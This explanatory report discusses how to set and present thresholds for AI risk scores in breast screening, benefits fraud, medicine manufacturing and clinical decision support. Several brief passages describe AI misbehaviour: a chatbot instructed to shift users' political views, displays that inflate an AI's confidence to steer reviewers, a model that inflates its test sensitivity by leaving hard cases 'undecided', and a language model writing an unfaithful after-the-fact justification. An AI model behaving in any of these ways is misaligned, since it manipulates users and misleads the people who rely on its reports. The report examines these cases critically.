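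Breast screening has a shortage of radiologists. Bernstein and colleagues simulated letting the AI rule out low-scoring mammograms so that no radiologist would read them. A threshold of 0.20 would have cut the workload by 75% but missed 141 cancers that radiologists had caught in practice. A threshold of 0.05 would have cut the workload by 36% and missed 30 such cancers. Choosing 0.20 over 0.05 means missing one more cancer for about every 400 additional readings saved.

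The lower threshold might not increase missed cancers overall, because radiologists with fewer mammograms to read could find some cancers that they now overlook. To offset the additional misses at 0.05, they would have to find roughly a quarter of the cancers they now overlook in the mammograms they still read. Bernstein and colleagues assume 30% for illustration, but say the true figure is unknown. If it were 10%, the threshold would lead to about 17 more missed cancers overall. Presenting 0.05 to a hospital as the safe setting would therefore be premature.

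### Round numbers in clinical data

Long-used thresholds can leave marks in the data. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, looked for such marks in hospital death rates. They used one set of records on pneumonia patients from 78 US hospitals in the late 1980s, and three sets from intensive care at a single hospital, spanning three decades. Their models add up a separate risk curve for each factor, such as age or blood pressure, so anyone can check each curve for jumps or dips.

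Several of the risk curves had jumps or reversals, although a curve should climb smoothly if untreated illness gets steadily more dangerous as a measurement worsens. Among the pneumonia patients, risk jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80. In intensive care, risk rose with blood sodium until about 150 mEq/L and then fell, and patients above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. The newest data showed a similar pattern for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, with risk highest at moderately raised levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and lower above that range.

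Lengerich and colleagues attribute this pattern to changes in treatment at these numbers. Clinicians replaced water and electrolytes more often around a sodium level of 150, and their use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6. If the treatment works, patients just past the threshold do better than slightly healthier patients who didn't get it. That would suggest lowering the threshold.

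The records alone can't establish this. Patients with very high creatinine may differ in other ways. For example, some will have been on dialysis for years and have come into intensive care for a reason unrelated to their kidneys. Some jumps may also reflect sparse data. Lengerich and colleagues accept that confirming a causal link would take prospective studies. Still, their explanation is plausible, at least for sodium, because the recorded treatments change at the same values as the death rates.

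Some of the marks faded as practice changed. In the newer data, the jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother, but the jump at 80 remained and the dip for high creatinine became stronger.

The dips are real examples of how treatment can make a score misleadingly low. A model trained on these records would rate severely raised sodium as less dangerous than moderately raised sodium. In the pneumonia data, patients with a history of asthma had 20% lower odds of death, probably also because of treatment.

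### Who sets the threshold and what reviewers need to know

A provider can measure how a model performs at many thresholds, but it doesn't know the consequences of a false alarm in a particular hospital or benefits office. Wynants and colleagues therefore reject the idea that the threshold is part of the model. The deployer should usually set the threshold, because it knows what action a flag triggers and how many staff it has. Bernstein and colleagues say the choice for mammograms should also account for patients' preferences, the law and the institution's tolerance for risk. In an interview in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Michael Bernstein says each practice must consider the trade-off for itself.

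Letting managers and professionals set the threshold alone is risky, because others bear most of the consequences. Wynants and colleagues note that doctors and patients tend to value health outcomes differently, and that patients' views ultimately matter more. When there is time to talk, a doctor can tell a patient the probability and let them apply their own threshold. A benefits office can't let each claimant set the threshold for being investigated, but it can ask claimants' representatives how much harm a suspension does.

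Asking experienced staff where they draw the line is not enough either. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* cites evidence that the thresholds clinicians state by intuition differ from those at which they treat patients. An organisation can check its staff's stated thresholds against their past decisions, and may find that it has been weighing false alarms against missed cases in a ratio nobody would defend.

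Reviewers need to know why a threshold was chosen as well as its value. If it was set by weighing false alarms against missed cases, they should know which action it was set for and how many false alarms the organisation accepts for each true case. Otherwise an officer who sees that nine in ten flags are false alarms may decide the tool is broken and stop following up on them. If it was set to match the number of cases staff can handle, reviewers should know that the cases below it are only lower in the queue.

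Knowing the reason for a threshold also helps reviewers avoid counting the same concern twice. Suppose an office chose a 10% threshold because missing a fraud is so costly, and an officer sees a claim with an 8% chance of fraud and investigates anyway to be safe. The threshold already includes that caution, so the officer is in effect applying a stricter rule than the office chose. But an officer may know something the rule left out. If a claimant has a newborn baby and no savings, a wrongful suspension would do more harm than the office assumed, which is a good reason to want stronger evidence first.

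Reviewers also need to know when a threshold changes, as the one for diagnosing diabetes did. Wynants and colleagues note that in 2013 two American heart organisations lowered the risk at which they recommended preventive treatment for cardiovascular disease, and that a later guideline from another US body raised it.

### Error above the threshold and error at it

The false discovery rate describes everyone above a threshold, and people naturally apply it to whichever case they have open. Suppose an office flags 100 claims with calibrated scores of at least 10%:

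| Score | Claims | Frauds expected | Chance that a flag is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 90% |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 70% |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 20% |
| All flagged | 100 | 23 | 77% |

The false discovery rate is 77%, but none of the 100 claims has a 77% chance of being a false alarm. The chance is 90% for a claim at the threshold and 20% for a top claim. An officer who applies 77% to every file will be too suspicious of claims at the threshold and not nearly suspicious enough of top claims.

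The average can also make a threshold look better than it is. Suppose the office is considering home visits, which are worth their cost only when the risk of fraud is above 20%. The flagged claims have an average risk of 23%, but 60 of them have a risk of only 10%, so 60 of the visits would not be worth their cost. The cost rule applies to the risk of each claim, or of the lowest-risk claim flagged, not to the group's average.

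The difference is large in real screening data. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, ranked about a million examinations from Norway with a commercial tool called Vara, whose users can set its thresholds as shares of all examinations. From their counts of cancers found at screening or within about two years afterwards, one can work out the risk in each slice:

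| Position in the ranking | Share with cancer in this slice | Share with cancer from here to the top |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 39% | 39% |
| 1% to 2% | 8.6% | 24% |
| 2% to 3% | 4.0% | 17% |
| 3% to 10% | 1.4% | 6.1% |

If a programme flagged the women with the top 10% of AI scores, it could truthfully tell radiologists that 6% of flagged women have cancer. But seven in ten flagged women would be in the lowest-scoring part of that group, where 1.4% have cancer.

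Overruling the tool also puts more at stake when a case lies further from the threshold. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss for a claim with an 11% risk is 0.89 if the officer acts and 0.99 if not, so a little extra knowledge about the claimant can reasonably change the decision. For a claim with an 80% risk, the expected losses are 0.2 and 7.2, and an officer would need very good evidence to close the file.

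### Error rates beside every score

AI tools give radiologists severity scores every day with little or no context. *Is a score enough?* (Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) lists six weaknesses of such scores. Different products use different scales, and a product's scale can change with an update. Two radiologists may read the same score differently, and one radiologist may read it differently after a year's experience. Radiologists usually don't know how scores are distributed among their own patients, and people interpret the colours that represent severity differently.

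As a remedy, they propose treating each score as if it were a threshold and showing two error rates beside it, calculated from the hospital's own past cases. The false discovery rate covers cases with that score or higher, and the false omission rate covers cases with a lower score. In their example, a breast cancer score of 0.2 has a false discovery rate of 98% and a false omission rate of 0.24%. They argue that a radiologist who knows these rates can better judge the patient's risk.

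It's an improvement on a bare 0.2, but neither figure is the patient's risk. The 2026 study of Mirai, which shares two authors with the proposal, has almost the same rates at 0.20 and counts the cancers at each score, so it can serve as a test:

| Mammograms | Share with cancer |
|---|---|
| All with a score up to 0.20 | 0.26% |
| Scores from 0.19 to 0.21 | 0.6% |
| All | 0.76% |
| All with a score above 0.20 | 2.2% |

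A radiologist who sees "false discovery rate 98%" beside a score of 0.2 will probably conclude that this patient has about a 2% chance of cancer. Women with scores close to 0.2 had about a 0.6% chance, slightly below the average for everyone screened. (Only 17 of them had cancer, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1%, which is still well below 2%.)

How well each rate reflects a woman's risk depends on her score. In *A universal translator for AI scores*, Chung, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) calculated the false discovery and false omission rates for 130,712 mammograms, of which 0.69% were positive. At the low end of the scale, the false discovery rate was 99.27%, which corresponds to a cancer risk of 0.73%. This is slightly above the average risk, even for a woman with one of the lowest scores, because the rate covers everyone with her score or higher, which is nearly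 all the women. The false omission rate there, 0.03%, is a much better guide to her risk. At the high end, the false discovery rate of 60.98% describes the few women with top scores fairly well, while the false omission rate of 0.65% is close to the average for all women. A reader would have to know which rate to use at each end of the scale, and neither is accurate in the middle.

The two rates show what would happen if the hospital recalled every woman with this score or higher, which is useful for choosing a threshold. A radiologist assessing one patient needs to know what share of past patients with about the same score had cancer, which is given in a row of a reliability table. Each row contains few cancers, so its figure is noisier than a rate for everyone above that score. Wider score bands would reduce the noise, and showing the number of cases behind each figure would help radiologists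 judge how reliable it is.

Either kind of figure would reduce several of the six weaknesses. Error rates mean the same thing for every product, and a hospital can recalculate them after an update. But radiologists could still disagree about when to order a biopsy, because two people who both read a risk as 2% can weigh a missed cancer differently. To agree, they need a shared threshold and the reasons for it.

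Rates also need careful wording. Bernstein and colleagues correctly define the false discovery rate as 1 minus the positive predictive value, but then describe it as the rate at which a given score or higher "is applied to a normal examination". Many readers would take that to mean the false positive rate, which is the share of normal examinations that score that high. For Mirai at a threshold of 0.20, the false positive rate is 25% and the false discovery rate is 98%.

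It is unknown whether the rates help radiologists. Bernstein and colleagues hypothesize that they do, and propose an experiment in which radiologists read the same images twice, about 30 days apart, once with the rates and once with the score alone. They expect the rates to produce closer agreement and fewer false positives. A fair trial should add a third condition in which radiologists see the risk at that exact score.

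### The "undecided" outcome

A tool with two thresholds can clear cases that score below the lower one, act on those that score above the upper one, and pass the rest to a person as "undecided".

The cost rule extends to referrals. Let a false alarm cost 1, a miss 9 and a referral r, and assume for now that the reviewer is always right. Referring has a lower expected cost than clearing when 9p is greater than r, and than acting when 1 − p is greater than r, so the undecided band runs from r ÷ 9 to 1 − r. If r is 0.45, the band runs from 5% to 55%. As r rises, the band narrows around 10%, the ordinary threshold, and it disappears when r reaches 0.9. Reviewer mistakes have the same effect as a higher r, so an office with overworked reviewers should send them fewer cases.

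Since the band lies around the threshold, "undecided" doesn't necessarily mean that the odds are even. Vara labels examinations "unclassified" when they fall between its two thresholds, and leaves them to radiologists. It classified 70% of the Norwegian examinations as negative and 3% as positive, which left about 27% unclassified. By Hovda and colleagues' counts, roughly 0.7% of the women in this unclassified group had cancer, close to the average for all women screened. A radiologist who took "unclassified" to mean an even chance of cancer would greatly overestimate the risk.

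Many tools define the band by confidence in the label instead, which puts it in the wrong place when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. For example, a camera system that inspects vials of medicine might report "undecided" when its confidence is below 70%. With two labels and accurate probabilities, that covers vials with a 30% to 70% chance of a defect. A vial with a 15% chance gets "accept, 85% confident". But if releasing a defective vial is nine times as bad as discarding a good one, the factory should reject any vial above 10%, so the system should have rejected this one or at least shown it to someone.

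### Draft rules for medicine factories

European regulators may soon add "undecided" outcomes to the rules for making medicines. In 2025, the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicine inspectorates, consulted on a new annex to their guide to good manufacturing practice. The draft, *Annex 22*, covers AI models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It applies only to models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input, and it would keep generative AI out of these critical uses.

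Under Section 9, the system should log the model's confidence score for each result during testing, "where applicable", and the model should have an "appropriate threshold" so that it makes predictions only when suitable. If confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model report "undecided".

The draft does not require confidence scores to be calibrated, and its example test metrics include sensitivity, specificity and accuracy but not calibration. It also does not connect the threshold to the consequences of mistakes, so the vial system could satisfy section 9 as written. A process expert must define the acceptance criteria, which are the test results a model has to achieve before use, but the draft does not specify who sets the confidence threshold.

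A model can improve its test results by leaving difficult cases undecided. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test vials are defective, and the model reports "undecided" for 100 vials, including ten of the defective ones. If it rejects 38 of the other 40 defective vials, a report that excludes the undecided vials could give its sensitivity as 95%. But the model has caught only 76% of all the defective vials, and whether the ten undecided ones are caught depends on what people do with them. An acceptance criterion should therefore specify how undecided cases are counted and how many are allowed.

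*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column in Pharmaceutical Online, interprets the threshold as deciding which cases reach a person. Its author, the consultant Sachin Bhandari, also describes a case that such a threshold might not have caught. A manufacturer used an AI tool to grade the risk of production incidents, and quality staff approved each grade. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products. At a packaging site, it looked for words such as "sterile", found none, and graded every incident low or medium, including some that should have been high. Each result looked plausible, and somebody noticed the pattern only after comparing several months of grades by site. An "undecided" option helps with unfamiliar cases only if the model's confidence drops on them, and often it doesn't.

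The annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online, after a consultation that drew about 1,300 comments. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had hoped to finish it by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 as the expected publication date. The text may still change a good deal. EMA's page on a workshop that summer, *Good manufacturing practice*, shows that the agency was reconsidering the exclusion of generative AI and asking experts what should happen when a safeguard detects uncertainty, including how to make sure somebody receives the case in time.

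## How display changes what people read

Once a benefits office has worked out that about 15 of every 100 claims with a fraud flag are fraudulent, it has to decide how to show this on screen. A designer can use a number, a word, a colour or a picture, but each leaves out some information.

| Form | The fraud flag in this form | What it conveys | What it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "15% risk of fraud" | How large the risk is | Which claims the 15% refers to |
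| Natural frequency | "15 of 100 flagged claims are fraudulent" | The size of the risk and the group it comes from | How much those 100 claims differ from one another |
| Verbal label | "High risk" | That somebody considers the risk high | The number and the cut-off |
| Colour band | A red bar | That the claim needs attention | The number, the cut-off and what red stands for |
| Dial | A needle on a curved scale | Where the score lies between the two ends | What the scale measures |
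| Icon array | 100 small figures, 15 of them coloured | The fraudulent and the honest claims together | Risks well below 1 in 100 |

### Percentages and frequencies

Most experiments on these formats come from medicine. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) reviewed 161 articles in which patients or other lay people read about a single probability. They found strong evidence that a risk seems larger when it is written as "1 in X", an effect that appeared in 16 of 22 findings. Percentages and "X in 100" gave similar impressions. So an officer who reads "about 1 in 7" will probably be more worried than one who reads "15%" or "15 of 100", though the risk is practically the same.

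Cen and colleagues write that people take "70 percent" to be less likely than "7 out of 10". In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, frequencies made side effects seem more likely than percentages did in three of four scenarios. But in two of the scenarios, the risks were 0.1% and 0.01%, and participants could answer only in whole percentages.

*Beyond Fracture Probability* points out that frequencies specify the group being counted, which is the better argument for using them. An officer who sees "15%" might think that the tool is 15% sure, or that 15% of the money is suspect. Writing "15 of 100 flagged claims" prevents both misreadings.

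Researchers use the term "natural frequency" in two ways, which makes the evidence look more contradictory than it is. *Beyond Fracture Probability* applies it to any statement of the form "X out of 100 people like you". Ancker and colleagues reserve it for a set of counts from one pool of cases, like those in the fraud table. The well-known finding that frequencies help even doctors is about the second kind. People are very bad at working out the chance of disease from a test's sensitivity and specificity, and much better when they have the counts. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* sensibly concludes that communicators should state the frequency readers care about so that readers don't have to calculate it.

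Counts can also make a test look worse. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, 329 people read test statistics both as counts (natural frequencies) and as odds with likelihood ratios. They found the counts easier to understand (a median rating of 19, against −15) but judged the test less accurate when they read them (−12, against 8). The fraud tool could be affected in a similar way. Both of the following statements are true, but "A flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 18" makes the tool sound better than "495 of 585 flagged claims are honest" does.

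Ancker and colleagues' *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (2025) describes a large study in which people remembered a cancer risk less well with each added decimal place, up to three. An office should therefore write "15%" and not "15.38%", especially since an estimate based on 585 flags has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Framing also affects both perceptions and intended behaviour, so "85 of 100 flagged claims are honest" will strike many readers differently from "15 of 100 are fraudulent". Giving both figures avoids choosing a frame for the officer.

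It is uncertain how far these findings apply to reviewers. The participants were patients and members of the public, and most read a figure once. The second part of the review also has 282 findings on how large or worrying a risk seemed, but only 67 on what people did or intended to do.

### Words, colours and pictures

Words are the least reliable of these forms. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* asked people in Scotland what "likely" meant in an avalanche forecast. Among users, 54% put it at 50% or less when they answered with a frequency, but fewer than 20% did when they answered with a percentage chance or a degree of certainty. Forecasters also answered with frequencies and were no closer to ordinary usage, and 53% of them put "likely" at 50% or less.

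*Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* (2024) recommends giving the numerical range with the word. According to the *Guidance*, readers agree more closely on the meaning if the number comes first. The fraud flag might then read "15%, which is high for this office". Few officers would guess that "high risk" alone describes a claim that is probably honest, although the label is defensible because 15% is fifteen times the average.

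A colour, like a word, can hide the difference between two scores. If everything above the cut-off is red, a claim with a 12% chance of fraud looks the same as one with an 80% chance. There is little evidence on the effect of colour alone, because designers usually combine it with a label or a dial.

*A Balancing Act*, an unpublished draft by Echeverry, compared dials with icon arrays in a mock-up of a child protection tool. All 225 participants read the same case and saw the same score, 57.5 out of 100, on a dial or as an icon array, with either a percentage or a text label. They then classed the case as low, medium or high risk. The average classification was nearly identical in all four groups, though participants who saw a percentage rated the tool as more useful (4.2 out of 5, against 3.8 or 3.9 with a label). This is weak evidence that display makes no difference to decisions, because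 the study used only one case, with a score near the middle, and Echeverry warns that some participants may have falsely claimed a social work background to get the $5 reward.

A dial can show any score, including a rank, but an icon array shows how many cases out of 100 have the outcome, so it is accurate only if the score is a calibrated probability. If a designer showed Douglas County's score of 20 out of 20 as an array with every figure coloured, they would be telling staff that removal was certain, when about a third of children with that score were removed.

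Icon arrays work well for real probabilities. In *Too Worried to Judge*, people rated risks of 20% and 33% differently when they saw icons, but gave them equivalent ratings when they read frequencies. The icons also seemed to have more emotional impact. Ancker and colleagues report that people remember arrays of human figures better than arrays of blocks, and that leaving out the unaffected figures changes how large a risk seems. In an array for a fraud flag, the unaffected figures are the 85 honest claimants, whom a designer might be tempted to leave out.

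### A bare screen and a full one

Many screens would show the fraud result like this, in red:

> FRAUD ALERT: HIGH RISK

A fuller version might read:

> This claim has been flagged for possible fraud. Of every 100 claims flagged at this office, about 15 are fraudulent and 85 are honest. Of every 100 claims overall, 1 is fraudulent. A claim counts as fraudulent if an investigator confirmed fraud within 12 months, under the office's usual checks. These figures come from the 10,000 claims received here last year, using version 3.2 of the tool. The tool does not use the documents and letters in the file. The next step is to phone the claimant. A flag alone does not justify suspending payments.

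The opening lines keep officers from reading too much or too little into the flag, and the next two items give the event, time window, population and assumed treatment. The last item shows officers where their own knowledge can help. If the tool produced calibrated scores, the first figure should describe claims with about the same score as this one.

The fuller version takes longer to read and gives readers more to misunderstand. In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026) gave 15 people a diabetes-risk display with a population average, a chart of how common each risk level was, and the model's performance figures. The participants often understood it better than they thought, but unfamiliar terms and ambiguous wording about risk still confused them. An office could always show the first line and the instruction, and put the rest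 one click away.

### What mock jurors did with error rates

Error rates may also matter in court, when a jury judges a reviewer's decision. Michael Bernstein and colleagues had proposed showing radiologists two error rates beside every AI score, and in 2025 he and his co-authors tested how those rates affect lay people. Participants read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing an abnormality, and judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for 652 people who read about a brain bleed and 682 who read about a cancer. Each person read one of five versions of the case.

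| Version | Sided against the radiologist: brain bleed | Sided against the radiologist: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and has a false omission rate of 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and has a false discovery rate of 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, jurors were much harsher on the radiologist when the AI had found the bleed the radiologist missed. Telling them that half of the AI's flags are wrong cut the share who blamed the radiologist by 24 percentage points, to slightly below the level with no AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors that 1% of its negative results are wrong (its false omission rate) cut the share by 16 points. In the cancer case, the same information lowered blame by only 6 and 7 points. With roughly 136 people per version,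 either of these smaller drops could be due to chance.

An error rate can therefore change a lay reader's judgement a great deal, and the direction of the change makes sense. If half of a tool's flags are false, a careful radiologist has to dismiss many of them and will sometimes be wrong. The false omission rate is harder to justify as a defence, because where bleeds are rare, even a poor tool can have a rate of 1%. Jurors may have taken the low rate to mean that the tool was reliable, and so that any bleed it missed must be hard to see.

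The jurors may not have understood the numbers. The researchers suggest that any mention of the AI's mistakes may have primed people to forgive human ones, which would explain why a high rate and a very low one both helped the radiologist. The experiment can't settle whether this is right, because it showed each rate at only one value. A direct test would show some jurors a false discovery rate of 5% and others 50%. The definitions are also easy to confuse. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the false omission rate as the proportion of AI results wrongly marked negative, but it is the proportion of negative results that are wrong.

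None of the participants were radiologists, and all of them knew the abnormality was there, whereas a radiologist has to combine a score with an image before anyone knows the answer. According to *Knowledge translation of prediction rules*, health professionals tend to interpret statistics better than the public but still have some difficulty, so the size of the effect on jurors is a poor guide to how radiologists would read the same rates.

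Radiologists also have a reason to follow flags they correctly read as weak. Grayson Baird, a co-author, says in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that several biases discourage them from disagreeing with AI, because disagreeing will count against them if they are wrong. In the follow-up experiment described there, blame fell to 53% when the radiologist had reviewed the scan twice.

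### Changing the score to suit the reader

If people misread accurate scores in predictable ways, a designer could alter the scores to compensate. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, used data from thousands of interactions to predict how people use AI advice, then changed the confidence they displayed. Overstating the AI's confidence improved people's final answers in tests on four tasks. Exaggerating confidence helps if people would otherwise give good advice too little weight.

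Cen and colleagues object to this approach. In their hypothetical example, a medical tool inflates a patient's score to encourage surgery, which hides the true risk from the doctor and the patient. They also call such adjustments brittle, because a doctor who reads a new study and changes practice overnight will keep getting scores that correct for the old habit until the tool is updated. Two doctors whose tools adjust scores in opposite directions will form different ideas of how dangerous the same symptoms are. Users who discover the adjustment may stop trusting the tool.

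These objections are arguments rather than experimental results, but the first is hard to answer. A reviewer who knew about the inflation could correct for it and lose the benefit, so the method works best on people who don't know.

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose showing reviewers less information rather than false information. Their method replaces the AI's score with a message such as "above 50" or "below 50". The cut-off is the score at which someone who had only the AI's score should change their decision. They tested the method on 149 loan specialists, who decided whether to approve real past applications and earned the same bonus for each correct approval or refusal.

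| What the specialists saw with the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's score from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the AI would have been right 82% of the time. After adjusting for which applications people saw, the advantage of the 50 cut-off over the full score falls from 4 points to 3 but remains statistically significant.

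Showing less information can sometimes lead to better decisions. Suppose an applicant has a 55% chance of repaying, so approval is the better choice. A specialist with a slight doubt may see 55, think of a coin toss and refuse, but approve if shown "above 50", which sounds more encouraging because it covers everyone up to 100. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if a designer knows what a reader thinks of a case, and the reader weighs evidence wrongly, some message with only two possible values will always beat the full score. For a reader who weighs evidence perfectly, the full score is best. Designers usually don't know the reader's view, and then only an experiment can show whether simplifying the score helps.

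Dreyfuss and Hoong say their method involves no deception, though it may work by making the specialist think better of some applicants than the bank does. Suppose 75% of applicants who score above 50 repay. A specialist who knows only that an applicant scored above 50 will put the chance of repayment at 75%, even if the bank puts it at 55%. If a risk is relative to the information behind it, as Dawid argues, 75% is the correct estimate for that specialist. It will be too high for some applicants and too low for others but right on average, whereas an inflated score is too high on average. The specialists also knew the cut-off and how well the AI performed with it, and the method still worked.

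Coarsening is therefore not deceptive, provided that readers know the cut-off. It still obscures the score, since an applicant at 51 looks the same as one at 99. It is also not much less brittle. The cut-offs of 30 and 70 did no better than showing no AI output at all, so a bank whose losses from bad loans rose would have to find a new cut-off. In the benefits office, a phone call is worthwhile above a 10% risk and a suspension only above 33%, so an officer who sees only "above 10%" can't tell whether a suspension is worthwhile.

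Dreyfuss and Hoong also suggest giving each specialist a personal cut-off, which they predict would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points. Personal cut-offs would bring back the problem of different realities, because two colleagues could see "yes" and "no" for the same applicant. Both messages would be true, but a reader would have to check the cut-offs to see that they didn't conflict.

The experiment's most important limitation is that the specialists knew nothing useful that the AI didn't. They did best by following the AI, and coarsening helped by getting them to follow it more closely. Reviewers are most valuable when they know something the AI doesn't, such as that a claimant moved because of a fire. To weigh that fact, they need to know whether the score was 12% or 80%. Dreyfuss and Hoong acknowledge a fact-checking experiment by other researchers in which coarsening had no advantage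 over the full score. When their own participants were offered a choice, 69 wanted the full score, 45 a two-way message and 35 no AI at all.

A tool could show the two-way message first and the score only on request. That would answer most of the objections, though the benefit might disappear if most reviewers asked for the score.

### Warnings on generated answers

Chatbot answers seldom come with a score, but many come with a line such as "AI can make mistakes". Most people learn nothing new from this. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 and found that 70% already believed generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents disliked general warnings and preferred advice about checking results.

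Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people handle false statements from AI and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, ChatGPT's standard warning did not affect whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task, though few researchers have tested them.

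More detailed warnings don't necessarily help people judge when to rely on a chatbot. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 people five scripted health conversations with a chatbot. One group saw only the usual one-line warning. The others first went through cards that each described a risk and gave an example of a bad answer. The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, and cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about general ones. But people's confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot didn't rise (3.85 with the cards, 3.97 without). Many participants wrote that people should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. The study did not test whether anyone got better at spotting bad answers, so the lower trust could be healthy caution or blanket suspicion.

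*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked with a chatbot instructed to change their political views. Some first read a one-paragraph warning that developers or users can prompt such models to persuade, and that a model may then present information selectively. The warning cut the change in their views by about half and did not significantly reduce their trust in generative AI. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable further difference, though that comparison was too small to rule out a moderate one. The experiments did not test the warning with a chatbot that wasn't trying to persuade, so it may also make people resist a balanced and accurate answer.

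Orchinik and Rand call their paragraph a general warning, but it describes a particular way of misleading people and so gives readers something to watch for. "AI can make mistakes" is too vague to do that. Someone has to test the system before anyone can write a more useful warning. Under a generated summary of a benefit claim, it might read, "In tests, this system sometimes credited one household member's income to another. Check each income figure against the payslip."

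## The basis for a recommendation

Knowing a risk isn't enough to decide what to do about it. A recommendation combines a prediction with a set of options and a weighing of their possible outcomes. Its basis is the inputs, evidence, method and value judgements it follows from. A reviewer who sees only the recommended action can accept or reject it but can't check its basis.

### One prediction, two recommendations

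Suppose two hospitals use software to advise on antibiotics for patients with a cough and a fever. Both systems give the same patient a 12% chance of bacterial pneumonia. Hospital A counts a missed infection as 20 times as bad as a needless course of antibiotics. Hospital B, which struggles with resistant bacteria, counts it as only five times as bad. If a needless course costs 1, the expected costs are:

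| Option | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics now | 0.88 × 1 = 0.88 | 0.88 × 1 = 0.88 |
| No antibiotics | 0.12 × 20 = 2.40 | 0.12 × 5 = 0.60 |
| Test first, then decide | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the only options are to treat or not to treat, hospital A's system recommends antibiotics and hospital B's recommends none. They differ because the hospitals have different action thresholds, about 5% and 17%, and the patient's risk lies between them. A doctor who works at both might wrongly suspect that one system is faulty and look for a nonexistent error in the prediction.

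The last row is for a test that is always right, with a penalty of 0.30 for delay and effort. Both systems would recommend this test if it were among their options, even though the hospitals still disagree about antibiotics. Software can only recommend options its developers listed, so a reviewer needs to see the list.

Many recommendations also need a separate prediction for each option. To choose between two antibiotics, a system has to estimate how the patient would do on each, and no past patient's record shows both outcomes.

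A description of how the model works can't replace the basis for a recommendation, because a doctor can't compare "a neural network with 40 inputs" with anything about the patient. General performance figures belong in the basis as evidence that the method works, but they are the same for every patient. Knowing that the system is right 90% of the time doesn't tell a doctor whether this recommendation is wrong.

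A justification written after a recommendation is made can be worse than none. Suppose the software recommended antibiotics because of a high white cell count that belonged to another patient. A language model asked to justify the advice might write a sensible paragraph about the patient's cough and fever. Those symptoms would support the recommendation, but they did not produce it, so the paragraph would not be faithful and the mix-up would stay hidden.

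### What the FDA asks software to show

The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US law, exempts software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from January that explains what a reviewable basis contains.

The first three criteria limit the exemption to software that works from medical information, such as test results and treatment guidelines, and that supports a professional's judgement without replacing it. Software that analyses medical images is still a device, however well it explains its results. Criterion 4 requires the software to be intended to let professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendations themselves.

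To meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling cover:

- **Intended use:** the purpose, the professionals who will use the software and the patients it is for.
- **Inputs:** the medical information it needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be.
- **Method:** a plain-language summary of the approach, such as an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning.
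- **Data and validation:** a description of the data, so that professionals can judge whether they represent their own patients, and the results of clinical studies, including any groups for which performance is untested or uneven.
- **Patient-specific knowns and unknowns:** relevant facts about this patient, and any missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

Two of the guidance's hypothetical examples are programs that rank drugs for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies. The cancer program passes because it supplies the full study reports, summarises how strong each study is and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program fails because, although it discloses its inputs, it neither supplies the full reports nor identifies the closest matches. A psychiatrist using it couldn't tell whether the top drug ranked first because of a large trial in similar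 patients or a small one in very different patients.

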